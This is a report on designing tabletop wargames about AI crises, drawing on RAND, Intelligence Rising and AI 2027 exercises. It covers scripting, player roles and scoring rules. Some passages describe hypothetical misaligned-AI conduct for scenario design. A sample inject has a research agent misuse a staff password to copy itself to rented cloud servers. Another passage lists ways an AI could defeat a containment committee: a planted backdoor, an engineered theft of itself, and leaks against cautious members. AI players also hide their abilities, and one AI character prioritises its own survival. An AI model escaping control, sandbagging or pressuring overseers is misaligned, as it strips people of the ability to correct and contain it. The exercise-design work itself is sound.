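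Players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested better defending critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They leaned towards more aggressive measures because they didn't know whether more attacks were coming.

The second turn revealed that the attackers were AI agents. The agents did not communicate, so nobody knew what they wanted. The players asked for ways to find out who had built or owned the agents, and whether the attack had been an accident. Every group wanted to strike back but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

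Some of the most useful discussion came when players worked out what the script's assumptions implied. Every group recommended large-scale coordination with companies and other countries, but players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks this would require. Two groups could not agree on what the public should do. Some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck systems the country needed for its recovery.

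### A second turn that the players cannot change

RAND's staff wrote both turns in advance, so a group that urged a shutdown and a group that wanted to confront China would face the same agents a week later. This suits the original purpose of the Day After method. According to *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game*, RAND first used the method to survey the Washington policy community, repeating a game many times to find the main schools of thought.

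The Robot Insurgency groups were hard to compare. The third group had one current or former official and 11 analysts, while all 11 players in the fourth were current or former officials. The scenario also changed slightly between runs. With only four runs, a difference between two groups could come from the mix of players, the changes to the scenario, or chance. Points on which all four groups agreed are better evidence, because they held despite these differences.

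With the linear script, the players never face the consequences of their advice. For example, a group might blame China and send the navy towards Taiwan, then learn a week later that AI agents were responsible and that it needs China's help. That would be a painful lesson in the exercise's main finding, but the group can't learn it if China's attitude is the same whatever the players did.

One branching paragraph would be enough to teach players that how they treat China affects its response. Staff could prepare three versions of China's reply for the second briefing. If the players have threatened China, nobody in Beijing answers the phone. If they have asked for help, China offers its own network records. If they have done neither, Chinese officials ask what the Americans know. A staff member picks the version during the break, and the rest of the briefing stays the same for every group.

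The script also made it easy for the players to learn who had attacked them. They had said that the government needed a faster way to trace such an attack, and a week later they had a confirmed answer. Without that answer, they might have spent the second hour arguing about China again and never discussed a rogue AI. H. A. DeWeerd, who also wrote about scenarios at RAND, accepted that designers sometimes have to give up some credibility to reach the question they care about, but thought they should tell the players what they had given up.

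Smith and colleagues plan to change the script between runs rather than during them. Future versions may let players trace the attack quickly or give infrastructure better protection. If staff change one thing at a time and run each version with several groups, they can learn how much that capability helps a cabinet.

RAND has revised a script in this way before. *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a RAND Day After exercise about cyberattacks during a conflict with Iran, which staff ran six times in evolving versions between January and June 1995. Its players also had trouble telling who was attacking. They broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would not be an effective defence, and some doubted it would even be possible in a crisis. Players raised the same doubt thirty years later about a different scenario, so the doubt is less likely to be a quirk of one script.

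### Scripts for other crises

A linear script is less artificial when the players could not have prevented the next event. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of a story that begins with China deciding to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI already and asks the government for support. The company might well have done so whatever the president had decided about China, so the players lose little by having no influence over it. Their advice again depended on a judgement that the script left open, which was whether the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage. Players who expected a lasting advantage wanted to act fast and bypass the government's normal procedures.

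The script that Shamir and colleagues used with officials in Europe takes away the players' best tool partway through. Criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for cyberattacks, and the government can pressure the developer because it helped pay for the model. Between turns, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, which anyone can download and run, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solves the problem. This event works whether the players were strict or lenient in the first turn. They can see that the rival is outside their control, so the release probably feels less like cheating than an event that cancelled their decisions.

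*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario in which somebody accidentally releases a virus designed with AI. The virus causes a pandemic while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The AI is only a tool in this scenario, and the players argued about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. A designer who wants to study loss of control needs a script in which restricting people is not enough, as in Robot Insurgency once the agents were spreading by themselves.

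The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, left more uncertain in its simulation at a Johns Hopkins symposium in Washington in April 2025. Tkeshelashvili and Tang, who ran it, briefed participants on AI risks, then presented a possible loss of control at an AI lab. They later introduced signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and a possible Chinese discovery of AGI. Each made the original incident harder to interpret. If foreigners were interfering, for example, a spy might have caused what looked like an AI acting by itself.

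Some participants played government bodies, including the CIA and the State Department, and others played China. In RAND's exercises everyone advises the same president, whereas a team playing China can deny or exploit an accusation. The organisers concluded that existing ways of responding to crises may not be able to handle the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. They may be right, but one session is weak evidence, because a script that keeps adding threats would strain most plans.

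### Writing an inject for an AI crisis

Scenario writers often decide on the crisis first and work backwards, as DeWeerd complained, so they may give the cause the least thought. In a loss-of-control exercise, this leads to an AI that "escapes" with no explanation of how. An inject is easier to believe if the designer knows which permission the AI used, where it went and how long that took. Players with technical knowledge will ask for these details, and a staff member who has to improvise them may give away too much.

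The sender of a message also has to be someone who could know its contents. A cloud company can see that an account has rented a lot of machines, but not that the program on them is trying to avoid retraining. If an intelligence agency reports that "a misaligned AI has escaped," the players no longer have to work that out themselves, which is their hardest task.

A good early clue fits several explanations about equally well, and a later one points towards the truth. Suppose the players think an employee, a thief and the AI are equally likely culprits. If they then find a clue that would turn up in 80 per cent of cases where the AI did it and 10 per cent of cases where either of the others did, the chance that the AI did it rises from a third to 80 per cent. The players can then act, though some doubt remains. If no such clue comes, they may stop trying to work out who did it.

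The message should also force a decision that has a downside either way. The sample below, with invented details, continues the story of the lab that tried to cut off its model.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Round 3, ten minutes after the start |
| From | Head of fraud at a cloud company, played by the control cell |
| To | The player who heads the lab |
| Delivery | A phone call, then the same words on paper |
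| Message | "This is an exercise. Eleven days ago somebody opened an account with us in your company's name, using a valid staff password. Last night it received two terabytes from your network, and it's now running 40 of our AI servers. Your IT desk has no record of it. We can't look inside the machines without a court order. Shall we switch them off? Whoever is using them will notice at once. This is an exercise." |
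| Ground truth | The lab's research agent may use that password to start training runs. It opened the account and copied itself there. |
| Decision | Switch the servers off now, or leave them running for a day to find out who is using them |
| If the lab switches them off | The copy stops, but the evidence on the servers disappears. The clue below arrives in round 5. |
| If the lab waits | The clue arrives in round 4, but by then a second copy has reached another company. |
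| Clue that settles it | The password's owner was on a flight without internet when the account opened. A log that the agent cannot alter shows the agent opening it. |
| In reserve | If the lab has not answered by the end of the round, the cloud company's lawyer calls to say that it will switch off the servers at noon. |

A quick calculation should confirm the figures in the script. For example, a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up two terabytes if each parameter needs two bytes. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours, so it could be done overnight.

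The designer can't judge alone how hard the puzzle is. Thomas Schelling, a strategist who took part in early crisis games, compared this to drawing a picture with a hidden face. The person who drew it can't stop seeing the face, and has to ask somebody else how obvious it is. The designer could test the phone call in ten minutes by reading it to two or three colleagues and asking what they think has happened. If they all name the AI immediately, the call needs another innocent explanation.

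### Events from the news

Designers have begun to use the incidents of 2026, as Epstein did with the July break-in at Hugging Face. RAND's published results for the exercises described here all predate that break-in. The European report came out at the beginning of July.

Mixing fact and fiction has good precedent. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's 2018 *Clade X exercise*, about a severe pandemic, combined parts of real past events with researched inventions. Jones argued in 1964 that a useful scenario set a few years ahead could start from current newspapers, with only the equipment changed.

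The posts that AI agents left on the German wiki would make an excellent scripted event with little change. In the exercise, a volunteer who looks after the site writes to a lab to complain about thousands of strange messages. A real volunteer could know about these messages, which might be spam, a student project or agents passing each other answers. The lab can ask the volunteer to delete the posts, which would alert any agents that someone has noticed, or to leave them up so the lab can read them.

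Players who follow the news may recognise a real incident and know how it ended, so designers should keep the technical cause but change the names and the outcome. Robert Levine, an early critic of crisis games at RAND, worried that acting out a plausible event makes people think it probable, and basing the event on a real one would probably strengthen that effect. The news also affects older scripts. Players of Robot Insurgency who had read about Hugging Face would probably suspect AI agents much sooner, and might need better evidence against China for the first turn to work as RAND intended.

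## Who should play, and in which roles?

A designer has to choose players as carefully as events, because a puzzle that takes one group an hour may take another a minute, depending on what its members have read. The designer also has to choose which governments, companies and other groups appear in the game. Organisers often make both choices with a single guest list, but the choices are separate, since a British student can play the Chinese president and an exercise for chip engineers can leave out the chip companies.

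### Which actors to include

According to Adler, everyone in the AI Futures Project's exercise plays a character with influence over AI development and its effects. The roles include the president and the AI, and may also include AI labs, China and Europe. Intelligence Rising has only two governments and two companies. The Endgame had the widest range of roles, including investors and the public.

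Including only a few actors can bias a simulation's outcome. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* raises the concern that a game with only the United States and China presupposes a conflict between them, and the two did go to war early in The Endgame. It favors several powers with shifting alliances, perhaps including the European Union, Russia and the Gulf states.

Each extra actor takes up time, though. If a round lasts half an hour and a private talk takes five minutes, a team can hold at most six talks. With four teams, each team can talk to every other team twice. With The Endgame's 13 or so teams, each can talk to only about half of the others.

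An actor should have a player only if it has a real decision to make in every turn and enough power to change events. Otherwise the control cell can play it. The Endgame originally included the EU, but Phoenix dropped it because the EU players apparently found little to do. This may have had more to do with the game than with Europe. In the wargame that Sentient Futures ran in Warsaw for animal-movement leaders, the EU mattered because it controlled a market and chip components that China wanted. It blocked chicken from Golden Wing, a fictional Chinese system of AI-run poultry farms, until China offered a cage-free version, and China later made a deal with it for the components. In a loss-of-control game, Europe would have plenty to decide if copies of the escaped model were running on servers in Germany or Ireland.

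In The Endgame, the players representing the public had no regular decisions to make, which may help explain why they staged a coup. Something similar happened in Warsaw. The players representing funders were frustrated by slow progress, and the US government had taken away some groups' non-profit status. One donor then tried to assassinate the president.

Real people might well turn to violence during a takeoff, but we can't tell from either game how likely that is. Players who have had nothing to do for an hour have a reason to cause trouble that real citizens lack, and they risk nothing by doing it. Designers can give these players peaceful ways to affect the game. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* suggests letting the public vote, run small businesses or found AI companies. A simpler rule, invented for this report, would let players representing the public set the government's approval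 rating each round, and the government would lose one of its moves if the rating fell below 30 per cent.

The table applies the test to an invented game that begins when a company suspects its model has copied itself. Each turn covers about a month.

| Actor | Decision in every turn | Power to change events | Who should play it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company that built the model | What to switch off and whom to tell | Controls the original servers and the records | Two or three players |
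| Its government | How far to intervene | Has the law, the police and the army | Two or three players |
| China | Whether to help, exploit the crisis or keep racing | Has its own models and data centres | One or two players |
| A cloud company | Which customers' machines to search | Controls servers where copies may be running | One player |
| The European Union | Little, unless copies are running there | Can order searches and close its market | A player only if the scenario involves European servers |
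| A chip maker | Nearly the same every month | Large, but too slow for this crisis | The control cell |
| Investors | Whether to sell | Can ruin the company, but probably not stop the model | The control cell |
| The public | Whether to obey and whom to blame | Can obstruct a shutdown or bring down a government | One player, or spectators |

A weak actor belongs in the game if the players came to learn about that actor. In the Warsaw game, the organisers wanted to know whether the animal advocacy movement's present strategies would survive rapid AI progress. The advocates ran large campaigns against Golden Wing in several parts of Africa, but these had little effect on shoppers who wanted cheap and reliable food. The advocates' weakness helped answer the organisers' question, though a designer who chose roles only by power might have left them out.

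The advocates' failures had several possible causes. One participant thought the players representing animal organisations were badly underprepared and that perhaps nobody had worked out a proper strategy beforehand. The organisers said that next time they would require more of the players' actions to concern animals instead of the AI race. A designer who includes the AI safety community in a game full of presidents and company heads should expect players to drift away from safety in the same way, and could reserve one of each team's moves for it.

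### One person for a whole community

In Adler's session, one person played the whole AI safety community, so that player had no one else in the community to disagree with. Real safety researchers disagree about whether to work inside AI companies, campaign against them or ask governments to stop them. A company can exploit these divisions, for instance by offering some researchers access to its models if they stop criticising it in public.

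The players in Warsaw represented about ten groups, with animal-welfare and animal-rights organisations played separately. The welfare and rights organisations formed a coalition early on, which became essential when major funders stopped supporting the rights groups and the US government froze or revoked some organisations' non-profit status. If one person had played the whole movement, the players could not have learned how important the coalition was, because there would have been no separate groups to form one and no weaker group that could be abandoned.

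The Endgame had the same problem with "Capital", whose three players shared one pool of money. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* argues that investors should act as individuals. One might sell shares in Google to buy into OpenAI, while another with less cash might care mainly about military AI. The paper also proposes dividing the public's role among leaders of particular groups, such as workers or opponents of AI, and giving each member of a company's team a fixed job. The chief executive would allocate resources, the chief technology officer would train models, and the chief operating officer would deal with other companies.

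Designers can also split governments, as Tkeshelashvili and Tang did with American agencies that had to coordinate despite different priorities and blind spots. Players can then see who was waiting for whom, so they are less likely to mistake a slow response for stupidity.

Splitting an actor into several roles uses up seats quickly. Suppose a game has 12 players. If three play agencies of the American government, three play officers of the leading lab and two play parts of the safety community, four seats remain for the AI, China, a rival lab and a cloud company, and nobody is left to play the public. A designer should therefore split the actor whose internal arguments matter most to the exercise, such as the lab in a game about whether a lab would shut down its best model.

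The Endgame's AI team had a different problem, which was that testers were unsure whether it was playing a machine. Players in a loss-of-control exercise should often be unsure who carried out an attack, as they were in Robot Insurgency, but they should know what character the person opposite is playing. The proposed successor would have the public's team play the human hackers, so that the AI team plays only machines. A name card stating which company built the model would also help.

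### Officials, lab staff, safety researchers and students

Shamir and colleagues report on three exercises that show what senior officials can add. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, ran the exercises. Officials played ministers dealing with the criminal use of FlowGPT.

The officials first struggled to decide whether they had a crisis. They debated when a wave of AI-enabled attacks stops being a routine problem and becomes a national emergency, and came away wanting governments to agree on thresholds in advance. They also recognised that acting against FlowGPT's developer would be awkward because the state had backed the company. Ministers would have to admit their own failure and damage a national asset. Engineers might have quickly recommended restricting the model without noticing these problems.

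The officials' knowledge of government also made their requests specific. They noted that national agencies had no basic assessment of how exposed government systems and critical infrastructure were, so nobody could decide what to protect first. They thought specific, practical advice to the organisations most at risk would be more useful than a broad public warning. They discussed whether to share intelligence about the threat only with trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with potential adversaries.

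The government had no reliable way to test FlowGPT independently, so it had to depend on the developer's voluntary and possibly biased risk assessments. Since the officials were all playing ministers, they could complain about this dependence but did not have to bargain with someone whose job was to protect the company. An organiser could add the pressure of bargaining by inviting one person from an AI lab to play the developer, with private information about the model's faults.

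The European scenario concerned criminal misuse, so it shows little about how ministers would treat an AI that acted for itself. They would probably depend on the developer even more, because the company's own logs might hold the only evidence that its model had escaped. The American players in Robot Insurgency had a similar problem. Smith and colleagues report that many of them wanted to be able to analyse a dangerous AI quickly, but noted that most people with the skills to do so work for private companies. No one in the game could say how much those companies would help.

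Lab staff know which permissions an AI agent usually has and who could cut off its access at night, but they may be reluctant to play out a scenario in which their employer's safety measures fail. An organiser can avoid this conflict of loyalty, and still use their knowledge, by having them play a rival company or a regulator.

A designer who can't recruit a company executive can still include a company. In the Alphabet game, the person playing China thought Alphabet's player acted much as the company's leaders might, building up its research staff and refusing to give up its lead. That is one opponent's opinion, but it makes sense because outsiders can learn roughly what a company wants from the news, whereas few know what a security service does at the start of a crisis.

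Safety researchers need the least briefing on misalignment, and many are keen to play, but a group made up mostly of them may produce an unusually cooperative world. In one game, the person who played China had guessed that the other players, who came through AI Safety Camp, would be kind people who wanted AGI to be safe and would prefer a happy ending even while playing hard-nosed politicians. The player asked for the part of China to exploit this, and it worked. Afterwards, the player judged that the two people playing the United States had been by far the most moral actors, although their country ended up in ruins. The lesson about trusting ruthless partners may be sound, but the game is poor evidence of how an American government would negotiate with China, because China's player was partly predicting the habits of acquaintances.

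Students are easier than officials to gather in large numbers, so a designer can use them to test the rules several times before officials play. But students may play a minister less convincingly, which would make the results weaker evidence of how governments would act. CSER notes that the developers of Intelligence Rising made each version for a different audience. This is sensible, since a game built for a cabinet may not work in a classroom.

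Organisers can also choose people for what they will do after the game. Sentient Futures invited people who could influence the direction of the animal movement, then gave them roles that fitted their expertise. Matching roles to jobs shortens the briefing and helps players spot mistakes in the scenario. But people rarely learn much about their own job in three hours, while an executive who plays a minister waiting for a company to call may learn a good deal.

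### Playing the office or playing oneself

One of the two people who played the United States in the Alphabet game alternated between trying to model how a Kamala Harris administration would act and behaving like an altruist who had infiltrated the government.

Late in the game, the American team felt so guilty about its part in the crisis that it offered to submit unconditionally to Chinese rule, hoping to restore cooperation. A real administration would be very unlikely to make that offer. The game had a populist president by then, so the game master gave the offer a very low chance of success, and the dice roll failed. In effect, the game master had taken on the role of the American government in opposition to the team assigned to play it.

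China's player was more ruthless but doubted that the performance was accurate. Concern for the country's reputation abroad had guided most of the player's moves, but the player thought real Chinese politicians care more about keeping their positions at home. A player can therefore be consistent, clever and hostile without acting as the real politicians would.

How closely players should imitate the real office-holder depends on the purpose of the exercise. If the designer wants to know how a crisis might unfold, a player who is wiser than any likely president makes the result misleading. If the designer wants to find a good response, a player who copies a real politician's mistakes wastes the participants' expertise.

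RAND uses what Smith and colleagues call "light roleplay". Players represent the interests and responsibilities of their assigned post, but they are not bound by it and do not have to imitate anyone who has held it. For example, the person playing the defence secretary should worry about the armed forces, but can recommend something that no recent defence secretary would have accepted. With some other groups, RAND drops the government roles and asks people to draw on their own experience.

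Light roleplay suits RAND's aim of finding out what a government would lack in a crisis, and officials don't have to imitate their bosses. But researchers then can't tell from the notes whether a real cabinet would accept the group's advice. Light roleplay would also be a poor choice for an opponent, because an American analyst who plays China's leader this way is likely to negotiate as an American analyst would.

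The AI Futures Project has tried a mixture of realistic and idealized roles. In the session in which China was unusually worried and competent, its player was supposed to regard both human extinction and American dominance of AI as unacceptable. The labs, the safety community and Europe were supposed to behave roughly as they would in reality. This let the players explore how much one better government could achieve in an otherwise realistic world, whereas a good outcome would have shown very little if everyone had been wise.

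Designers can prevent some of the players' wavering by stating on the role card whether to act as the present office-holder would or as a sensible person with the same duties. For the two or three biggest decisions, players could also write down what the real office-holder would probably have done. If the player acting as president signs a treaty but notes that the real president would have refused, staff can record both that the treaty was useful and that somebody would have to persuade the real president to sign it. These notes are guesses, and they will be better when the player has worked for such a person. Sentient Futures warned that its results were only as good as the players' ability to see the world as their characters would.

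### Moves that nobody thinks of

Even faithful players can make only the moves they think of. In the less disastrous ending of *AI 2027*, a company committee locks the shared memory that copies of its misaligned AI use to coordinate. A reader asked why the AI, which ran the company's cybersecurity, would have allowed this. It could have planted a hidden way back into the network, let a competitor steal a copy of it and blamed the theft on weak defences, or leaked embarrassing facts about the committee members who favoured caution.

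Kokotajlo replied that none of this had happened in the project's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. He doubted that the first two moves were as safe for the AI as the reader believed. He still thought it was the best objection the scenario had received.

A move that never comes up in many games could still occur in a real crisis. If a typical AI player has a 5 per cent chance of thinking of a particular trick in each session, there is a 28 per cent chance that it won't come up in 25 sessions. If the players come from the same circle and share a blind spot, the chance in each session may be close to zero, and running more sessions will not help. Human teams may also overlook a simple way to contain the AI.

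The most direct remedy is to recruit someone with a different background. A penetration tester, who is hired to break into companies' networks, would probably have thought of the hidden way back in. A former political aide might be a better choice for the leaks. Experts who can't attend can send in ideas beforehand, and so can critics on the internet, as that reader did for free. The staff could print these ideas on cards and give the AI player three to use or ignore. They could also give the lab's player a few ways to contain an AI. As with RAND's prepared options, the staff should record which moves came from the cards.

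## What should the players be trying to achieve?

Players need goals to choose between good options. For example, the person playing a lab can switch off an escaped copy of its model or leave it running for a day to see who is using it, and the better choice depends on what that player is trying to achieve. Designers have set players' goals in four ways.

The first approach is to reward teams for getting ahead of the others. In the online game of Intelligence Rising in which Alphabet broke the international agreement, the game master tracked each team's military power, soft power (influence), budget and cyber power. A team won if it stayed three points ahead of every other team on any one of these for a full round.

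*Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* argues that it makes no sense to declare a winner for controlling a certain share of the world's data centres when superintelligence might destroy humanity. For a successor to The Endgame, it suggests giving each faction its own very specific victory conditions, probably known to everyone. Every other faction would lose if the AI met its conditions, so players would want to hold the AI back while still looking for chances to sabotage each other.

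The AI Futures Project's exercise has roles but no winner. Adler and the other players pursued their characters' goals and hoped the story would end in peace. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance invited people to a session of the same game. Its invitation, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, asks players to act as their characters realistically would, so that together they build the most plausible future they can.

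RAND asks its players only to recommend a course of action to the president, which leaves them to work out what the country should want. In RAND's scenario about a Chinese crash programme, the players' advice depended on whether the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage. A rule that a three-point lead wins the game would have settled that question in advance.

### The Singapore Agreement

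Five people played the online game. Two played the United States together, and one each played China, Alphabet and the Chinese technology company Tencent. China began with five points of cyber power and the United States with four, so China's player had to widen a one-point lead over the United States to three points, and stay three points ahead of both companies.

China's player had planned to build up AI, but switched to cyber power at the start of the first round because other teams would struggle to trace it. China spent four points of soft power on a public complaint that AI was advancing dangerously fast. It offered to behave responsibly if the United States and Alphabet shared their technology, and threatened to catch up by itself if they didn't.

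The American team wanted cooperation, so it first proposed that everyone publish their safety research. It then negotiated a broader treaty, which the players called the Singapore Agreement after their voice channel. The United States would stop Alphabet's capabilities research, China would stop Tencent's, and safety results would be public. China gave up some cyber points to monitor Tencent, which won American support. The treaty had no arbiter, and early drafts gave governments no way to check on each other.

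The talks survived a clash off Taiwan in which each side sank one of the other's ships. The game master ruled out AI negotiations for that round, and China backed down because the agreement required peace. All four teams eventually signed.

Meanwhile, China's secret cyber programme had brought it close to the winning margin. One project on the research board, autonomous cyber weapons, would have let the Americans or Alphabet catch up. The treaty banned it, so one of the American players suggested to the other, and to Alphabet, that the government ignore a violation. Alphabet instead pursued human-level AI, and did so openly because its player misunderstood the secrecy rules.

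The rest of the world turned against the United States for breaking a treaty it had sponsored. Protests from the left and the right led to riots and terrorism, and a populist won the presidency. China used three points of military power to attack Alphabet's headquarters and seven points of cyber power to damage its servers and block an American military response. China's player later explained that the breach gave China a moral case that America's partners found hard to dispute, and that the attack also weakened a rival.

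The American team offered to submit to Chinese rule, but its dice roll failed. It then defended Alphabet while the company made its last roll for AGI, which also failed. The new president answered China's attack with strategic nuclear strikes on Chinese technology companies and cyber forces. China's coalition had already spread its cyber power widely, so it survived and gained a decisive advantage. Years later it deployed a safe AI system and used it to establish a Chinese-led communist world government. The United States was close to collapse.

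### What the American player was afraid of

The player who proposed looking the other way was worried that China would meet a win condition, and did not claim that Chinese cyber power would be a catastrophe for the world. Autonomous cyber weapons were attractive because they would "prolong the game", a reason no president could have.

Afterwards the player thought it should have been obvious that another team's victory was better than everybody's defeat. If you care enough about the world's survival, it hardly matters who wins. The player had noticed this while playing but decided not to act on it, for the sake of a fun, competitive game.

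The rules had never rewarded the Americans for cooperating either. The player had started the treaty because cooperation seemed "cool", gave it up when the rules created a reason to compete, and later wished for a version in which everyone could win together.

The scoring rule doesn't explain everything the players did. By defending Alphabet, the Americans were helping another team to win, which presumably earned them nothing. They did it because a victory for Alphabet seemed better than one for China, and a real administration might well think the same. Real governments also fear being vulnerable to a rival's hackers, so a real president might have broken the treaty for better reasons. We can't learn from the game whether one would have, because the scoring rule would have pushed a player towards breaking it either way.

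Gruetzemacher and colleagues see similar behaviour across their games. States accumulate soft, military and cyber power because any of the three can win the game, although a cyber lead seldom ends a game early. The designers describe Intelligence Rising as implicitly zero-sum (one team's gain is another's loss) and say deceit is therefore unsurprising. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, the facilitator may privately ask each team whether it is complying. Usually at least one team with a lot of AI research capacity is not.

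### One treaty, three ways to score it

An example with invented numbers shows how the rules can lead cooperative players to race. Two teams have agreed to stop dangerous AI research. If both keep the agreement, there is no disaster, and each has an even chance of winning by other means. If one breaks it, that team wins 80 per cent of the time, and in the other 20 per cent its AI destroys everybody. If both break it, the chance of disaster is 40 per cent and each team wins 30 per cent of the time. A win is worth 100 points, and the table shows a team's average score.

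| This team | Other team | Chance of disaster | Only winning counts | Disaster also costs 200 points | Keeping the agreement is a win for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps | Keeps | 0% | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Breaks | Keeps | 20% | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Keeps | Breaks | 20% | 0 | −40 | 0 |
| Breaks | Breaks | 40% | 30 | −50 | 30 |

If only winning counts, each team does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does. A team that breaks it gets 80 points instead of 50 if the other team keeps it, and an average of 30 instead of 0 if the other team breaks it too. Both therefore break it and average 30 points, although they could have had 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when neither team is greedy or hostile.

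In this version, nobody gets any points in a disaster, but this shared loss doesn't restrain the teams, because losing to the AI is no worse for a team than losing to its rival. If each team also loses 200 points in a disaster, each does better by keeping the agreement, whatever the other does. With these numbers, the penalty has to be more than 150 points, or one and a half times the value of winning. Players would still race if the penalty were 100 points, even though that sounds severe.

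The size of the penalty matters most to a team that is about to lose. Suppose China will win next turn, and the Americans can stop it only by deploying an untested AI. If only winning counts, they should deploy it even if it has a one in a hundred chance of being safe. With a penalty of 200 points, they should deploy it only if that chance is better than two in three.

A designer can get the same effect by making defeat less terrible. If a team scored more than 60 points when its rival won, both would keep the agreement even without a penalty for disaster. Something similar happens in the story of Intelligence Rising when players negotiate well. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that an agreement protecting the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states was critical to success, because a state that expects to lose its independence may attack before its rival can deploy.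 They point out that it is hard to make sure the winner honours the agreement afterwards.

In the last column of the table, everyone can win, as the American player wished. Keeping the agreement is now the best choice if the other team keeps it, but still the worst if the other team does not. A team should therefore keep it only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that the other team will too. This is probably the most useful version for teaching, because players have a reason to spend their moves on inspectors and other ways of checking. With a heavy penalty for disaster, they would keep the agreement without any checks, and might conclude that treaties are easy.

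### Separate goals

Different goals for each faction give players more to bargain over, but a designer can easily bring back the single winner by accident. Contrary Research gives each of its five teams a win condition. The United States has to keep its lead in AI and stay stable at home, China has to close the gap in computing power, and Europe has to prevent any one actor from dominating. The software also tracks four private scores for each team and reveals them at the end, when the highest total wins. Two teams that both met their win conditions would still compete for the top score.

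The published rules don't include an outcome in which every player loses. The leading lab's win condition requires it not to build something it can't control, but China's doesn't mention dangerous AI. A Chinese team could meet its win condition while the world was losing control of AI, unless the model that keeps score gave everyone a lower score.

Before the first session, a designer can try to describe one ending in which every faction meets its goal. If no such ending exists, the players will find out sooner or later and start to race. The group that adapted Intelligence Rising into three-year rounds keeps each team's goals and weaknesses secret, which makes it harder for players to discover whether such an ending exists. Secret goals are realistic, and guessing at them is good practice for diplomats. Public goals, as proposed for The Endgame's successor, help players notice possible deals,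 which matters more in a game with only a few short rounds.

The rule that everyone loses if the AI wins also needs care in a game with a goal draw. Adler's character put its own survival first but otherwise meant people no harm, so it could have achieved all its goals while people were doing well. If such an AI wins, it isn't clear that the president should lose. The rule works better if it defines losing by what the humans lose, such as the ability to replace their own governments, rather than by whether the AI succeeds.

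A shared loss may also fail to motivate trailing teams. A faction that can no longer meet its goal gets nothing whether a rival or the AI wins, so it may stop caring which does, or even help the AI out of spite. One participant in a discussion of these exercises suggested that players who can't win could try to lose less badly. The rules can encourage this by awarding points for partial success, for example half the points to a China team that failed to catch up but kept its country independent.

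### After the last turn

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players make many of their worst decisions at the end of the game. Companies heading for transformative AI often neglect safety until the last moment and then hurry to fill the gaps. Negotiations between states usually fail under time pressure, and when states do reach an agreement, a defection often leads to cyber or military conflict in the closing minutes.

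One reason is that players don't have to live with the results. In the Alphabet game, the United States fired nuclear weapons at China, and the game master's summary assumed that the rest of the world was relatively unaffected. China's player objected that the American collapse alone would have caused a global recession. But there was no further turn in which the American team could face a recession, so the strike had almost no consequences for them.

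The same effect may partly explain the designers' most striking finding. In almost all of their games, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the chance to delay for safety, and no team took it. A team that delays on the last turn never gets to deploy, whereas a real company could still deploy six months later.

A designer could separate the two by letting a cautious team roll after the game has ended. In the invented ten-sided die example, a team with three safety results had a 50 per cent chance of a safe system. If waiting added two safe numbers, the chance would be 70 per cent, though a rival that didn't wait might win or wreck the world first. If teams still refused to wait, that would be much better evidence that companies won't wait either.

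Hiding which turn is last also discourages other kinds of recklessness. Suppose a team that breaks a treaty has an 80 per cent chance of winning if the game stops there, but only 20 per cent if it goes on, because the others will unite against it. A team that keeps the treaty has a 50 per cent chance either way. On a known last turn, breaking the treaty is the better choice. If there is only a one-in-three chance that the game will stop, breaking it wins 40 per cent of the time, so keeping it is better. Breaking the treaty is better only when the chance of stopping is above a half.

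The die roll suggested earlier, after the fifth and sixth rounds, gives that one-in-three chance. But four games in nine would reach the seventh round, which everyone would know was the last. Players can also guess when the game will end from the scheduled finishing time, so the organisers could announce a time half an hour later than they need and use the extra half hour for a longer debrief.

None of this helps when a player's own move ends the game, as it usually did in the free-form version of Intelligence Rising that CSER describes. The team about to build radically transformative AI was making the most dangerous decision in the game, and it knew the game was ending. One more short round after deployment would make that team deal with the protests, the frightened neighbours and the AI system itself.

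If there is no time for another round, players can describe what follows. The group with three-year rounds ends its game with a final set of events that result from the players' last actions. A designer could instead ask each player to take a minute to explain how their character is living with the result a year later. The American president would have had to describe the fallout from the strike, China's reply and the state of the economy. Players need to know from the start that they will be asked to do this, because a player who finds out after firing the missiles can no longer change that decision.

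Some recklessness at the end is realistic, since presidents leave office and a chief executive facing dismissal may gamble. In Intelligence Rising, the United States holds an election every two turns, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the American team sometimes spends the turn before an election only on trying to win it. A designer who wants to study such pressures can put them on the role card, where everyone can see them.

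### Playing without a winner

If rules for winning distort decisions this much, the simplest answer is to remove them. In the AI Futures sessions, one AI player refused to build a more powerful successor, and another hid its abilities so that society could adjust smoothly. These were among the most surprising events in the sessions, and both would have been less likely if the players had been collecting points for capabilities. A president who isn't trying to win can also concede something important because the country needs peace.

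*Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, written by the designer who wants to make a successor to The Endgame, grants that a simulation with no win conditions feels more "scientific", but argues that players need some kind of win state to find the game satisfying. This is a strong argument for a game that has to sell tickets, because people who pay for an evening's entertainment may drift into side conversations or stop working on their plans once they see that nothing depends on them.

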